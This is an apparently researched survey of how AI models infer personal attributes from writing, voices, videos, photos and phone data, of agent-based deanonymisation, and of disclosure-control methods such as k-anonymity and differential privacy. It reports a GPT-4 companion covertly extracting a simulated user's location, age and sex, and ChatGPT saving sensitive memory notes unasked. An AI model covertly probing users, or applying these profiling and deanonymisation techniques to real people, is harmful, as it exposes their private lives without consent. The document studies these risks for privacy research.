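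Claude guessed the author's race correctly 79% of the time, no better than always answering "white", since 79% of the authors were white. It correctly identified 96% of white authors, 22% of Hispanic authors, 17% of Black authors and at most 3% of Asian authors. It guessed sex correctly 69% of the time, against 54% for always giving the most common answer, so it made about a third fewer mistakes. It did slightly better than this baseline on political ideology (35% against 31%) and no better on the other six attributes.

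The posts averaged 92 characters, and more than half contained a link, so they often held very little information. This probably explains most of the gap between Claude's results and those on Reddit histories, but the studies also differ in their models and in who supplied the labels. Accuracy also depends on the model. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were right about half the time on test comments before the researchers applied a defence.

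Most of this evidence is in English and shows little about how accuracy varies between languages. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.3 to look for health information in chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They noticed that the model handled several languages but not Nigerian ones such as Hausa. A model that handles a language poorly will probably also profile its speakers poorly, which might protect them for now.

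### What a chatbot can learn about its user

A chatbot can also ask questions to draw out personal information. To test this without deceiving real people, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play both sides of a conversation. One copy acted as a friendly companion that secretly tried to learn the user's location, age and sex. The other played a user instructed not to reveal them. Over 224 conversations, the companion's first guess was right 60.3% of the time for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. The result for sex is only modestly better than chance, but the result for location is far above chance.

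People can also reveal a lot to a chatbot that isn't prying. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 conversations based on the profiles of real respondents to a US health survey. Claude played the user and treated personal details as private by default. From a single conversation, another model could recover about seven to nine of the 21 items in a profile (33% to 41%). Its first guess on those items was right 76.5% of the time.

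All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, which is unsurprising given the topic. More surprisingly, long conversations and very distressed users did not account for most of the exposure. The simulated users disclosed about as much overall as people in real counselling transcripts. But Claude had access to the whole profile while writing, so it may have revealed details in ways that a person wouldn't.

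Some chatbots also keep notes about their users, which lets clues build up over many conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 such notes from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 volunteers. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being asked, though the researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few. About 7% of the notes held special category data, which includes health and religion and gets extra protection under Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. More than half of the volunteers had at least one such note, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks.

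This was mostly record-keeping, since 84% of the notes came directly from what users had said. Zaman and Hoque found something closer to inference in the histories of 1,057 users, where ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting notes about diagnoses. They did not check whether the diagnoses were right.

### Do models treat people differently after guessing who they are?

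A model that infers a user's identity might adapt its answers to that identity, which researchers call implicit personalisation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models inferred a user's race, sex, age, income or disability and gave answers that reflected stereotypes about the user's group.

Researchers usually test whether a model infers a user's group by comparing its answers in matched conversations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares conversations that differ only in cues such as food, hobbies and cultural references, and that never name the user's group. If the answers differ, the cues must be responsible. However, the model could be responding to a hobby itself, without inferring anything about the user.

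In the main experiment by Pagan and colleagues, models picked ten posts to recommend out of every hundred, without being given any information about the authors. The models favoured authors aged 65 and over. They also strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of the posts by that age group and 15.3% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. A model that favours news will therefore favour older people even if it does not infer anyone's age. Adjusting for topic, length, tone and similar features reduced the differences between groups by a median of about a third, but most of them remained. The remaining differences could reflect inferred identity or unmeasured features of the writing.

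There is stronger evidence that models respond to identity when users state it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that irrelevant statements about a user's identity made answers less accurate and less useful, but it did not test inferred identity. According to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), very explicit cues bias answers more than subtle ones do. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, chat history and explicit descriptions, and finds that the conclusions depend on which cue researchers use, so a result from one kind of cue is weak evidence about the others.

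### Guessing a user's age

Chatbot operators may want to estimate users' ages so that they can restrict what minors do. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested a case likely to fool an age-estimating system. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers to an exam question about happiness. The 17-year-old's was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was a joke about hockey tickets. Lee asked five recent models and the older GPT-4o to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes, and separately to estimate the ages without a list of options.

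| Model | Answers matched to the right writer | Teenager's answer matched to an adult | Teenager's age estimated correctly without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 0% |

Random matching would get a third right. When the models had no options to choose from, an estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of the truth or was a range that included 17. The three weakest models reported an average confidence of between 73% and 88%, so their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Reminding the models that people adjust their writing to their audience improved the results of GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model but had no detectable effect on the three weakest.

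Lee used only three texts, chosen because they run against stereotype, so these figures don't estimate how often models misjudge age. An operator would also normally have much more text, as Khan and colleagues did. But a system that took formality for maturity would miss teenagers who write formally.

If few users are minors, a system that rarely mistakes an adult for a minor can still restrict many adults for each minor it catches, as in the Facebook example. An operator's error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator reports missed minors and restricted adults separately.

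### From attributes to a name

Inferred attributes can also help an attacker identify a pseudonymous writer, because each one rules out some candidates. Suppose a forum has 89,000 members, of whom half share the writer's sex, 10% are in the same age band, 1% live in the same city and 2% do the same job. If these facts are independent, the first three leave about 45 candidates, and all four would match fewer than one other member on average. In reality the facts are correlated (a city may have many programmers), so the pool shrinks more slowly.

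Guesses can also be wrong. If each of the four is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 52% of the time, so an attacker who rules out anyone who doesn't match all four would rule out the right person in nearly half of cases. A language model can weigh all the evidence and tolerate a mismatch. It can also use details that fit no standard category, such as an unusual project or a favourite film.

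In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify people from their real online accounts. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers and gave the rest to AI agents, which are models that can search the web and carry out several steps on their own. The agents named the right person in 226 cases (67%), named the wrong one in 25 and mostly abstained in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

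People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile make little effort to hide their identity, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Among 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agents appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the numbers are uncertain.

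They also tested the attack on a fixed pool of candidates to see how it scales. Precision is the share of the attacker's claimed matches that are right, and recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly finds. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the language models reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, reached 0.1%. At 90% precision, the language models' recall fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

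How much people write makes a large difference. In another test, the researchers split each account of Reddit users who discuss films into two halves and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

In all these fixed-pool tests, everyone had a match. In practice, many of the people an attacker looks for won't be in the pool, and any name the attacker gives for them will be wrong. Suppose an attack finds 50% of the people who are in the pool, gives the wrong name for another 3%, and names somebody for 1% of those who aren't in it. Its precision is 94% if everyone is in the pool but only 33% if one person in a hundred is. The attacker can restore precision by requiring stronger evidence, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person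 in 10,000 had a match, one version of their attack would still find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision.

Some of these results might come from memorisation, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the models' training data. The researchers doubt that memorisation explains them all, because letting the models reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. They also think a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. On this view, the main change is that the search has become cheap enough to run on thousands of people.

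Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested tools that identify authors from their writing, after removing the true author from the list of suspects. The tools tended to pick someone who shared a demographic characteristic with the true author, such as sex, age or native language. People could therefore be at greater risk of being wrongly blamed for an account because they resemble the person who used it.

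## What can models infer from voices, photographs and video?

A recording of speech contains the same words as a transcript, so a model that can profile writers can also profile speakers. The sound adds further clues. Most men have longer and thicker vocal folds than most women, which gives them lower voices. The shape of the throat and mouth affects timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note. An accent hints at where someone grew up. Illness can also change a voice. Parkinson's disease, for example, often makes speech quieter and more monotonous.

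Older voice systems turned speech into text and passed only the text to a language model, so the model never received the speaker's pitch or accent. Newer audio language models receive the sound itself. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of these models. An encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, a projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model answers the user's question from the sound and the text together.

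The encoder splits the recording into short, overlapping windows and turns each one into a list of numbers. A ten-second clip might consist of 160,000 measurements of the sound wave. If each window covers 400 measurements and starts 160 measurements after the start of the previous one, the clip yields 998 windows. Some systems then replace the lists with entries from a fixed set of sounds, which can lose details of tone. Others keep the original numbers, and Luo and colleagues note that this preserves much more of how a person speaks.

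### Which attributes can models hear?

Wang and colleagues built HearSay, the benchmark with the empty-audio test, to find out which of these clues general-purpose models can use. It has 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures. A program extracted the speakers' attributes from their official biographies. The researchers discarded any attribute the program had only inferred and checked the rest by hand. Weight, health and some of the ages came from existing research datasets. The researchers told 13 models to ignore the words and judge the speaker from the sound, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

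The table compares the results with random guessing. The second column gives the number of categories in the paper's worked examples, and the third is based on the assumption that these are equally common, since Wang and colleagues describe them as well balanced.

| Attribute | Options | Random guess | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
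| Health (ill or healthy) | 2 | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Income | 3 | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% |
| Social class | 3 | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Accent | 7 | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% |

The open models identified sex almost perfectly. On average, they did somewhat better than chance on accent and age, no better than chance on weight, and worse than chance on the other four attributes. No model did better than chance on health. The health clips are coughs, laughs, sighs and similar noises instead of speech, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model could detect Parkinson's disease from a conversation.

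The last column shows the highest of 13 scores for each attribute, which makes the results look much more alarming. The figures on income and education come from Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and no other model scored above 21% on education. Wang and colleagues summarise their results as showing that inference from audio beats random guessing by 46.4%. That figure matches the gap between the best score on sex (96.44%) and 50%, and no other attribute has a gap as large.

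Some of the better scores may not depend on the audio. The model MERaLION gave much the same spread of answers to empty audio as to real recordings, particularly on social attributes such as income, yet its 51.74% on income was the second-best result. A model that ignores the recording should get about a third right if the three income groups are equally common, so either the groups were not equally common or MERaLION made some use of the sound. The score from always naming the most common group would help show which.

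Wang and colleagues also gave models transcripts of the clips instead of the audio. Even the best transcript scores were below the audio scores and below random guessing. This supports the claim that the models used the sound, most clearly for accent. The words that models quote in the accent examples, such as "Stella", "slabs" and "Wednesday", match a passage that linguists often ask people to read aloud. If every speaker read the same passage, the transcripts would be identical and could reveal nothing about accent. The test is less informative about the lectures, whose words probably contain some clues about education. Scores below chance there suggest that models often declined to guess from a transcript or gave answers that the marker could not match to a category.

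Refusals affect the audio scores in the same way, since HearSay counts them as wrong answers. Dividing each score by the share of clips that the model did answer gives a different picture:

| Model and attribute | Refused | Score, counting refusals as wrong | Score on the clips it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio, education | 65.0% | 20.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, income | 46.3% | 34.6% | 64.4% |
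| MiniCPM-o 2.6, income | 95.5% | 1.1% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o-Audio, sex | 63.4% | 4.3% | 11.7% |

By this measure, GPT-4o-Audio is about as good as Qwen3-Omni-Flash at judging education, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly better than Qwen3-Omni-Flash at judging income. The models may have answered only the easier clips, so the last column probably overstates their ability. Still, it suggests that a model can score low on HearSay and be able to infer these attributes. GPT-4o-Audio's 11.7% on sex needs another explanation, because random guessing would get half right. The model presumably often described the voice without saying whether the speaker was a man or a woman, and the marker counted these answers as wrong but not as refusals.

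Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the most capable models more dangerous. When they prompted models to describe the voice and reason step by step before answering, Qwen3-Omni-Flash improved by 22.1% on accent, 10.8% on income and 7.0% on education. Other models got worse, including Kimi-Audio, which fell by 13.7% on income. It is hard to know how large these effects are, because Kimi-Audio scored only 1.98% on income in the main test and so can't have fallen by 13.7 percentage points from there. If the figures are relative changes instead, Qwen3-Omni-Flash improved by only about six points on accent.

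### Can a voice profile single someone out?

Knowing a few attributes of an unknown speaker in a recording narrows the search for who it is. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, tested this with 72 celebrities from VoxCeleb2, a collection of speech from YouTube. They described each person by sex, age (three bands), accent (29 categories, using nationality as a stand-in) and profession (six kinds).

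To infer sex, age, accent and profession from sound, researchers used an existing speaker-recognition network that turns a recording into 192 numbers. They trained a small classifier for each attribute on those numbers, using recordings of people other than the test speakers. With many recordings of each test speaker, the classifiers were right 99% of the time on sex, 83% on age, 75% on accent and 60% on profession. With one recording, accuracy fell to 76% on age, 64% on accent and 53% on profession.

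The age result is weaker than it looks. The study's baseline, which guesses at random in proportion to how common each class is, is 71% accurate on age. With three age bands, that accuracy is possible only if about 83% of the speakers fall in one band. Always guessing that band would therefore match the classifier's accuracy with many recordings and exceed its accuracy with one.

Rahman and colleagues then counted how many of the 72 speakers shared each profile, a number they call *k*. Using the true attributes, 38.9% of the speakers were unique (*k* = 1), and using the inferred ones, 31.9% were. The share with fewer than five people in their group, which the researchers consider too few, rose slightly from 65.3% with the true attributes to 68.1% with the inferred ones, so the classifiers' mistakes did not protect people by this measure.

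A unique profile is useful to an attacker only if it identifies the right person. The researchers simulated an attacker who has one recording of each unknown speaker and many labelled recordings of known ones. The attacker infers a profile for everyone and looks for exact matches, picking at random if several people match. The attack worked better with inferred profiles of the known speakers than with their true attributes. This may be because the classifiers repeat their mistakes. If they classify a Dutch speaker as German in both sets of recordings, the two profiles still match.

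Four such broad attributes wouldn't single anybody out in a large population. They allow 1,044 combinations, so a city of a million people would average about 960 people per combination, and far more for the common ones. Rahman and colleagues argue that 72 speakers are enough for their purpose because earlier research found that attribute profiles isolate people even in large datasets. Whether profiles do so depends on how detailed the attributes are, and a full date of birth separates people much better than three age bands do. The risk is greatest when an attacker already has a short list, such as the staff of one office.

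### Using two models together

Audio models tend to have less world knowledge than text models and are worse at explaining their answers. In *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio correctly identified a speaker's accent as Scottish, but called the same speaker American when asked to include its reasoning. Across a test set, asking for reasoning cut its accuracy on accents from 39.6% to 26.7%.

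Their solution, called Gifts, divides the work between a text model and an audio model. The text model reads a transcript and a description of the background sounds, then writes instructions for the audio model on what to listen for. The audio model makes a guess, such as that the speaker is wealthy. The text model then writes short questions about clues that would support the guess, and the audio model answers each with "True", "False" or "Uncertain". If the text model judges the guess unreasonable, it prompts the audio model for a second one and chooses between the two. Finally, it combines the results from all the clips of one person.

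Gifts scored an average of 86.7 out of 100 over 12 attributes, compared with 76.9 for the best audio model alone and 69.6 for the best text model using only written descriptions. Near misses earn partial credit, so these scores aren't accuracy rates. For example, an income estimate scores higher the closer it is to the right value.

The researchers built the test's 80 profiles by combining public recordings at random, so the profiles don't represent real people. For attributes such as occupation, experts had searched for sounds typical of each value. A high score therefore means that the models associate the same sounds with an occupation as the experts do, not that they could identify the occupation of a real person, whose recordings may not be typical. A second test used 40 characters from new American television dramas, and writers and actors usually make a character's background easy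 to recognise.

Before building Gifts, Wang, Yang and colleagues ran a simpler test on recordings of real people. Qwen2-Audio correctly identified a patient's disease 48.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random guessing. In HearSay, by contrast, no model could tell ill people from healthy ones. The obvious difference is that the patients in this test were talking. Some of the information may have come from their words, though, because one of the three sources was a set of interviews about psychological distress.

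They also compared Gifts with 50 human listeners, who could use search engines and language models. The listeners scored 67.3 in 34.7 minutes, and Gifts scored 89.8 in 8.2 minutes. The comparison covered only three of the invented profiles, so one mistake on an attribute such as sex would lose 33 points. The comparison is good evidence that Gifts is faster than people but weak evidence that it is more accurate.

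### Everyday videos

Zhang and colleagues had better data for their study of personal videos, because the people who filmed the videos supplied the answers about themselves. They collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had already posted online, with a median length of about 26 seconds. Models and 60 human judges tried to infer seven facts about each video's maker.

GPT-4o-mini's 77% on occupation came from answering only 3.5% of cases, and the same problem affects the other attributes. For each attribute, the table shows the most accurate result in the paper's main results, how often that model declined to answer, and the most right answers any model gave per 100 cases.

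| Attribute (options) | Highest model accuracy, on answered cases | Cases that model declined | Right answers per 100 cases, best model | Right answers per 100 cases, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | 88% | 57% | 62 | 67 |
| Age (6) | 73% | 34% | 48 | 56 |
| Marital status (4) | 88% | 90% | 25 | 48 |
| Education (5) | 57% | 29% | 41 | 38 |
| Income (6) | 58% | 71% | 25 | 23 |
| Occupation (22) | 68% | 57% | 32 | 30 |
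| Location (free text) | 45% | 70% | 28 | 21 |

In the second column, the models beat the humans on every attribute. In the last two columns, the humans lead on sex, age and marital status, and the models lead on the other four attributes by two to seven answers per 100. The fourth column gives the models an advantage because it shows the best of 13 combinations of model and input for each attribute. However, the humans gained some points from lucky guesses that a cautious model would not have made.

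The humans were not a very strong benchmark. They were 23 years old on average, they hardly agreed with each other, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Their 600 judgements, six per video, covered only about 100 of the 508 videos. The evidence suggests that current models are roughly as good as young, untrained viewers at this task, and can be much more accurate on a small share of videos that the models select. An attacker who wants to profile a few people out of millions might care only about that small share.

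Zhang and colleagues also argue that video exposes people in a new way because models can interpret behaviour over time. When they shuffled the frames to test this, accuracy fell from 72% to 61% on marital status and from 43% to 39% on occupation. But the model usually declined to answer about 90% of the marital status cases, so that result probably comes from about 50 videos or fewer. In a broader comparison, full videos were not significantly better than single frames, while a set of sampled frames was about five points better. Seeing several views of a scene seems to help models more than seeing the action in order.

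Accuracy depended heavily on what the video showed. It averaged 12% when a person was visible for less than a fifth of the time and 39% when someone was visible for most of it. The researchers got the age right for 80% of fashion videos but only 22% of travel videos. Close-ups also revealed more than long shots.

### Do models know which clues they used?

People who want to post a video could ask a model what in it reveals sensitive information about them, then hide it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this would work. They asked a model which objects contributed to each guess and by how much, then obscured every object of one type and ran the model again. If those objects had contributed to the guesses, accuracy should fall.

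Hiding the people in a video reduced accuracy by 7.2 points on occupation and 5.9 on age. Hiding televisions, which the model had rated as important for income, reduced accuracy on income by 5.0 points. The model also gave mobile phones a contribution of 92.9% when it guessed where people lived, but hiding the phones made these guesses more accurate by 8.6 points.

Stated and measured importance correlated fairly well for sex (0.71) and age (0.60), less well for occupation (0.35), and not statistically significantly for location (0.17). Someone who hid what the model named would therefore get the least protection for location, one of the facts most useful for finding them. The test hid only one type of object at a time, so it could miss cases where two objects reveal the same thing and hiding either one alone makes no difference.

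### Connecting several images

A collection of photographs often reveals more than a single one. One picture might show a face, another the same face outside a house, and a third an address on an envelope. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make such connections. They invented 40 people, gave each one ten images and a written description, and collected 1,119 images for simpler tests of whether models could read private details. They evaluated more than 50 models.

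In the simpler tests, models had to recognise identifiers such as names and faces, spot indirect clues such as health, and copy out the details exactly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 0.579 out of 1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 0.505. In the harder tests, models had to decide whether two images showed the same person, match known facts to the right individual, or follow a chain from a face to a location to an identity. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored highest on these, with 0.874.

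The two sets of tasks use different measures, so that number does not mean that models find it easier to connect facts about people than to read them. The invented people's images also share clear links, such as a repeated name or face, which real collections may lack. MultiPriv, like HearSay, counts refusals as failures. It is best read as a test of whether a model can assemble a profile once the pieces are available.

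### A phone's worth of data

Smartphones already keep photos, contacts and calendars together. An app given access to photos or a calendar also gets whatever a model can infer from them, though the permission request doesn't mention this. For the Harvard-led study *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See to show people these inferences. In the study, 465 US adults installed the app and gave it access to at least some of their photos, contacts and calendar events, plus their current location and, on iPhones, their reminders.

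The app took only ten photos from each phone, giving preference to screenshots, photos marked as favourites and folders with names containing words such as "private" or "secret". It also used the locations stored in photos, treating the most common one as the person's home and the most distant ones as trips. For contacts, it kept the area code, name and organisation, the last because people often use that field to note how they know someone ("Tinder", for instance). Two open models from Meta analysed the data, and one of them drafted guesses from everything except the photos. A final step picked the five guesses for each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.

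About a quarter of the guesses concerned location and 17% concerned money. Others concerned relationships (11.3%), medical conditions (8.5%), religion (4.5%), mental health (2.6%), politics (2.4%) and sexual orientation (1.4%). Priva-See correctly inferred that one participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took Concerta for it. It also treated a calendar entry for an ultrasound as a sign of pregnancy, and inferred from organisation names in a contact list that someone was probably Mormon.

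Some results involved little inference. For example, the system copied one participant's car insurance policy number directly from the data. Exact addresses appeared in 1.9% of the guesses. Other guesses were about family members or friends, who had not consented.

Participants rated each guess themselves:

| Rating | Share of guesses |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
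| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

About three guesses in ten were therefore wrong. The most common mistake, a third of those the researchers classified, was about income. Priva-See often assumed that people earned as much as their neighbours, but the participants were poorer than average, with 28.7% earning less than $25,000 a year. Other guesses had the wrong date or the wrong person. Priva-See told one participant that they probably owned or rode a horse, based on a photo of the participant's daughter.

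Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study in which data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time about sex and age group. The comparison favours Priva-See, which could choose what to guess and so avoid facts it was unsure of. Also, 23.9% of its guesses were about "you or someone close to you", which makes them true of more people than guesses about the user alone. The natural baseline would be how often participants accept guesses written for somebody else, but there is no figure for this. Still, specific correct guesses, such as the Concerta prescription, are very unlikely to be luck.

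The researchers consider their accuracy a lower bound because an advertising company could use better models, more photos and more computing time. That seems likely for attributes that the data reveal well, but it is less clear for income, where the problem was a false assumption about neighbourhoods.

People were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate guess made them uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was sensitive. Some disliked errors because of the possible consequences. One participant, whose income Priva-See had overestimated, worried that the tax authorities or burglars might believe the guess. Others were pleased when Priva-See overestimated their wealth or success.

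A smaller study, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), found a similar mixture. In it, 18 people rated 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own conversations. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

After using Priva-See, participants said they were less comfortable giving a social media company access to each of the four kinds of data they were asked about. The drop was largest for photos and smallest for contacts, which they had been reluctant to share from the start. In answers to an optional question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not, although about a quarter of that 28% said they were already careful. Thirteen people said they would now be more comfortable sharing. The study had no comparison group and did not check which permissions participants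 later granted to other apps. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

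## When does a statistical inference count as disclosure?

Priva-See often estimated people's incomes from what their neighbours earn, and national statistics offices publish figures of this kind. A census office has to publish how many people live in each district, how old they are and which ethnic groups they belong to, while keeping each household's answers confidential. Methods for doing both are called statistical disclosure control, and researchers still disagree about which inferences from published figures count as a failure of these methods.

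In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, most of them at the US Census Bureau, give the textbook definitions of three kinds of disclosure. An identity disclosure happens when someone finds a particular person in the released data, for example by recognising the only 97-year-old in a village as Mrs Olsen. An attribute disclosure happens when someone learns a fact about a person, even without finding that person's record. If a table shows that all nine households on Mrs Olsen's lane receive housing benefit, her neighbours learn that she does. An inferential disclosure happens when someone can work out an identity or an attribute with high probability. If 95% of the district follows one religion, a guess that Mrs Olsen follows it is probably right.

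In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal that would rule out all of these. Dwork (2006) describes it in *Differential Privacy*: nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they couldn't learn without it. By that standard, the figure on religion is a breach if it changes anyone's guess about even one resident.

### Hiding people in groups

Suppose Marta's hospital wants to publish patient records for researchers. Removing names isn't enough, because a colleague who knows Marta's age and postcode could look for the one record that matches. The hospital therefore replaces exact ages and postcodes with ranges until at least four patients share each combination. The table is then 4-anonymous. In general, a table is k-anonymous if at least k people share each combination of identifying facts.

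| Age | Postcode | Diagnoses of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 41xx | Myasthenia gravis (all four) |
| 40–49 | 41xx | Myasthenia gravis, multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy |
| 50–59 | 41xx | Flu, asthma, diabetes, migraine |

Marta is 34 and lives in postcode 4127. The colleague can't tell which of the four records for her age group is hers, so there is no identity disclosure. But all four patients have myasthenia gravis, so the colleague learns her diagnosis with certainty. The table passes the test because k-anonymity puts no condition on the sensitive column. *On the Complexity of t-Closeness Anonymization and Related Problems* (2013) credits Machanavajjhala and colleagues with formally raising this problem, known as the homogeneity attack.

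One version of their remedy, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. The patients in their thirties fail this test. Those in their forties pass it even at l = 4, but an employer who knows that a 45-year-old was a patient can infer that the person has a neurological disease, which may be all the employer wants to know. *Publishing Microdata with a Robust Privacy Guarantee* (2012) illustrates this similarity attack with a group whose diseases are all nervous problems.

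l-diversity also works badly when a value is rare. Suppose that 1% of all patients have HIV. A group with two positive and two negative patients passes at l = 2, although it raises the suspicion about each of them from 1% to 50%. A group of four negative patients fails, although it reveals almost nothing. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) accepts that l-diversity can be counterproductive in such cases, but defends it because any l above 1 stops an attacker from being certain.

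Another remedy, t-closeness, requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to differ from the mix in the whole table by at most a threshold t. One simple measure of the difference is the share of a group's records that would have to change for the two to match. With t = 0.1, a disease that affects 45% of all patients may affect 55% of a group, which is a small change, but one that affects 1% may affect 11%, so each member of the group appears eleven times as likely to have it. *Publishing Microdata with a Robust Privacy Guarantee* similarly criticises t-closeness for limiting only the cumulative difference.

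These conditions also reduce the detail in the data. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) reports that k-anonymity with a minimum group size of ten produced groups averaging 45 people in a collection of census records. Adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised the average to nearly 1,300.

All three methods are also vulnerable when two organisations publish data about the same person. Suppose Marta's group at one hospital has myasthenia gravis, asthma, gout and flu, and her group at another has myasthenia gravis, migraine, anaemia and diabetes. If she went to both for the same illness, it must be myasthenia gravis. Each table is 4-diverse, but together they reveal her diagnosis, which l-diversity is supposed to prevent. *Composition Attacks* found that l-diversity and t-closeness did better than k-anonymity against this intersection attack but still allowed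 considerable breaches.

### Why no useful release meets Dalenius's goal

Better grouping can't achieve Dalenius's goal, because Dwork proved that no useful release can. In her example, height is sensitive, and an attacker knows only that the American radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That reveals little to someone who doesn't know the average. Once a statistics office publishes average heights by nationality, the attacker can subtract two inches to get Gross's height. The release exposes her even if she was never in the office's data.

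The general proof replaces the remark about Lithuanian women with something like an encrypted message. The message states a person's secret, and its key depends on figures the office is about to publish, so anyone who holds the message can read it only after publication. Any release that contains something people couldn't have predicted can supply such a key, so only a useless release is safe against every attacker.

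Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Inferential or Differential*, doubt that this matters much in practice. They argue that "two inches shorter than average" is already revealing to a human attacker, just as it would be to hear that someone takes HIV tests ten times as often as average, whatever the average is. This is a fair point about the Terry Gross example, but it doesn't answer the coded message example, because that message means nothing to anybody before the release. Few attackers will hold anything like that, but a census office can't list what attackers know or what they will find out in the next twenty years.

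### Differential privacy

Dwork proposed to measure how much a person's risk rises because their data are in the database. Her measure, differential privacy, applies to the method that produces a release, and the method has to involve chance. Let M be the method, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one person's records added or removed. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

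Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0 the results are equally likely with and without the person, so the release can reveal nothing about anyone's data and is useless. Larger values allow more accurate results but weaken the protection. Many systems also add a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side, which roughly means the limit may fail with probability δ.

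Kifer, Abowd and colleagues explain differential privacy with an invented census respondent, Jessie, who is 52. The census counts 523 women of that age with her record and 522 without it. An attacker who knows about the other 522 could learn her age from the exact figure, so the census office adds a random error. A common choice is Laplace noise, in which each step of one away from zero makes an error e^ε times less likely. Jessie's record changes the true count by one, so it can make any published figure at most e^ε times more or less likely. The error averages about 1 at ε = 1 and about 10 at ε = 0.1. Neither matters much for a count of 523, but an error of 10 makes a count of three useless.

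The limit on results is also a limit on what an attacker can come to believe. Suppose that an attacker thinks it equally likely that Marta did or didn't take part in a survey, and that her taking part has no connection with anyone else's data. The odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the published result multiplies those odds by how much more likely it is with her data than without, which at ε = 1 is at most 2.718. The odds can therefore rise to 2.718 to 1, a probability of 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or about 73%. Other values of ε give these limits:

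| ε | A 50% belief can rise to | A 1% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
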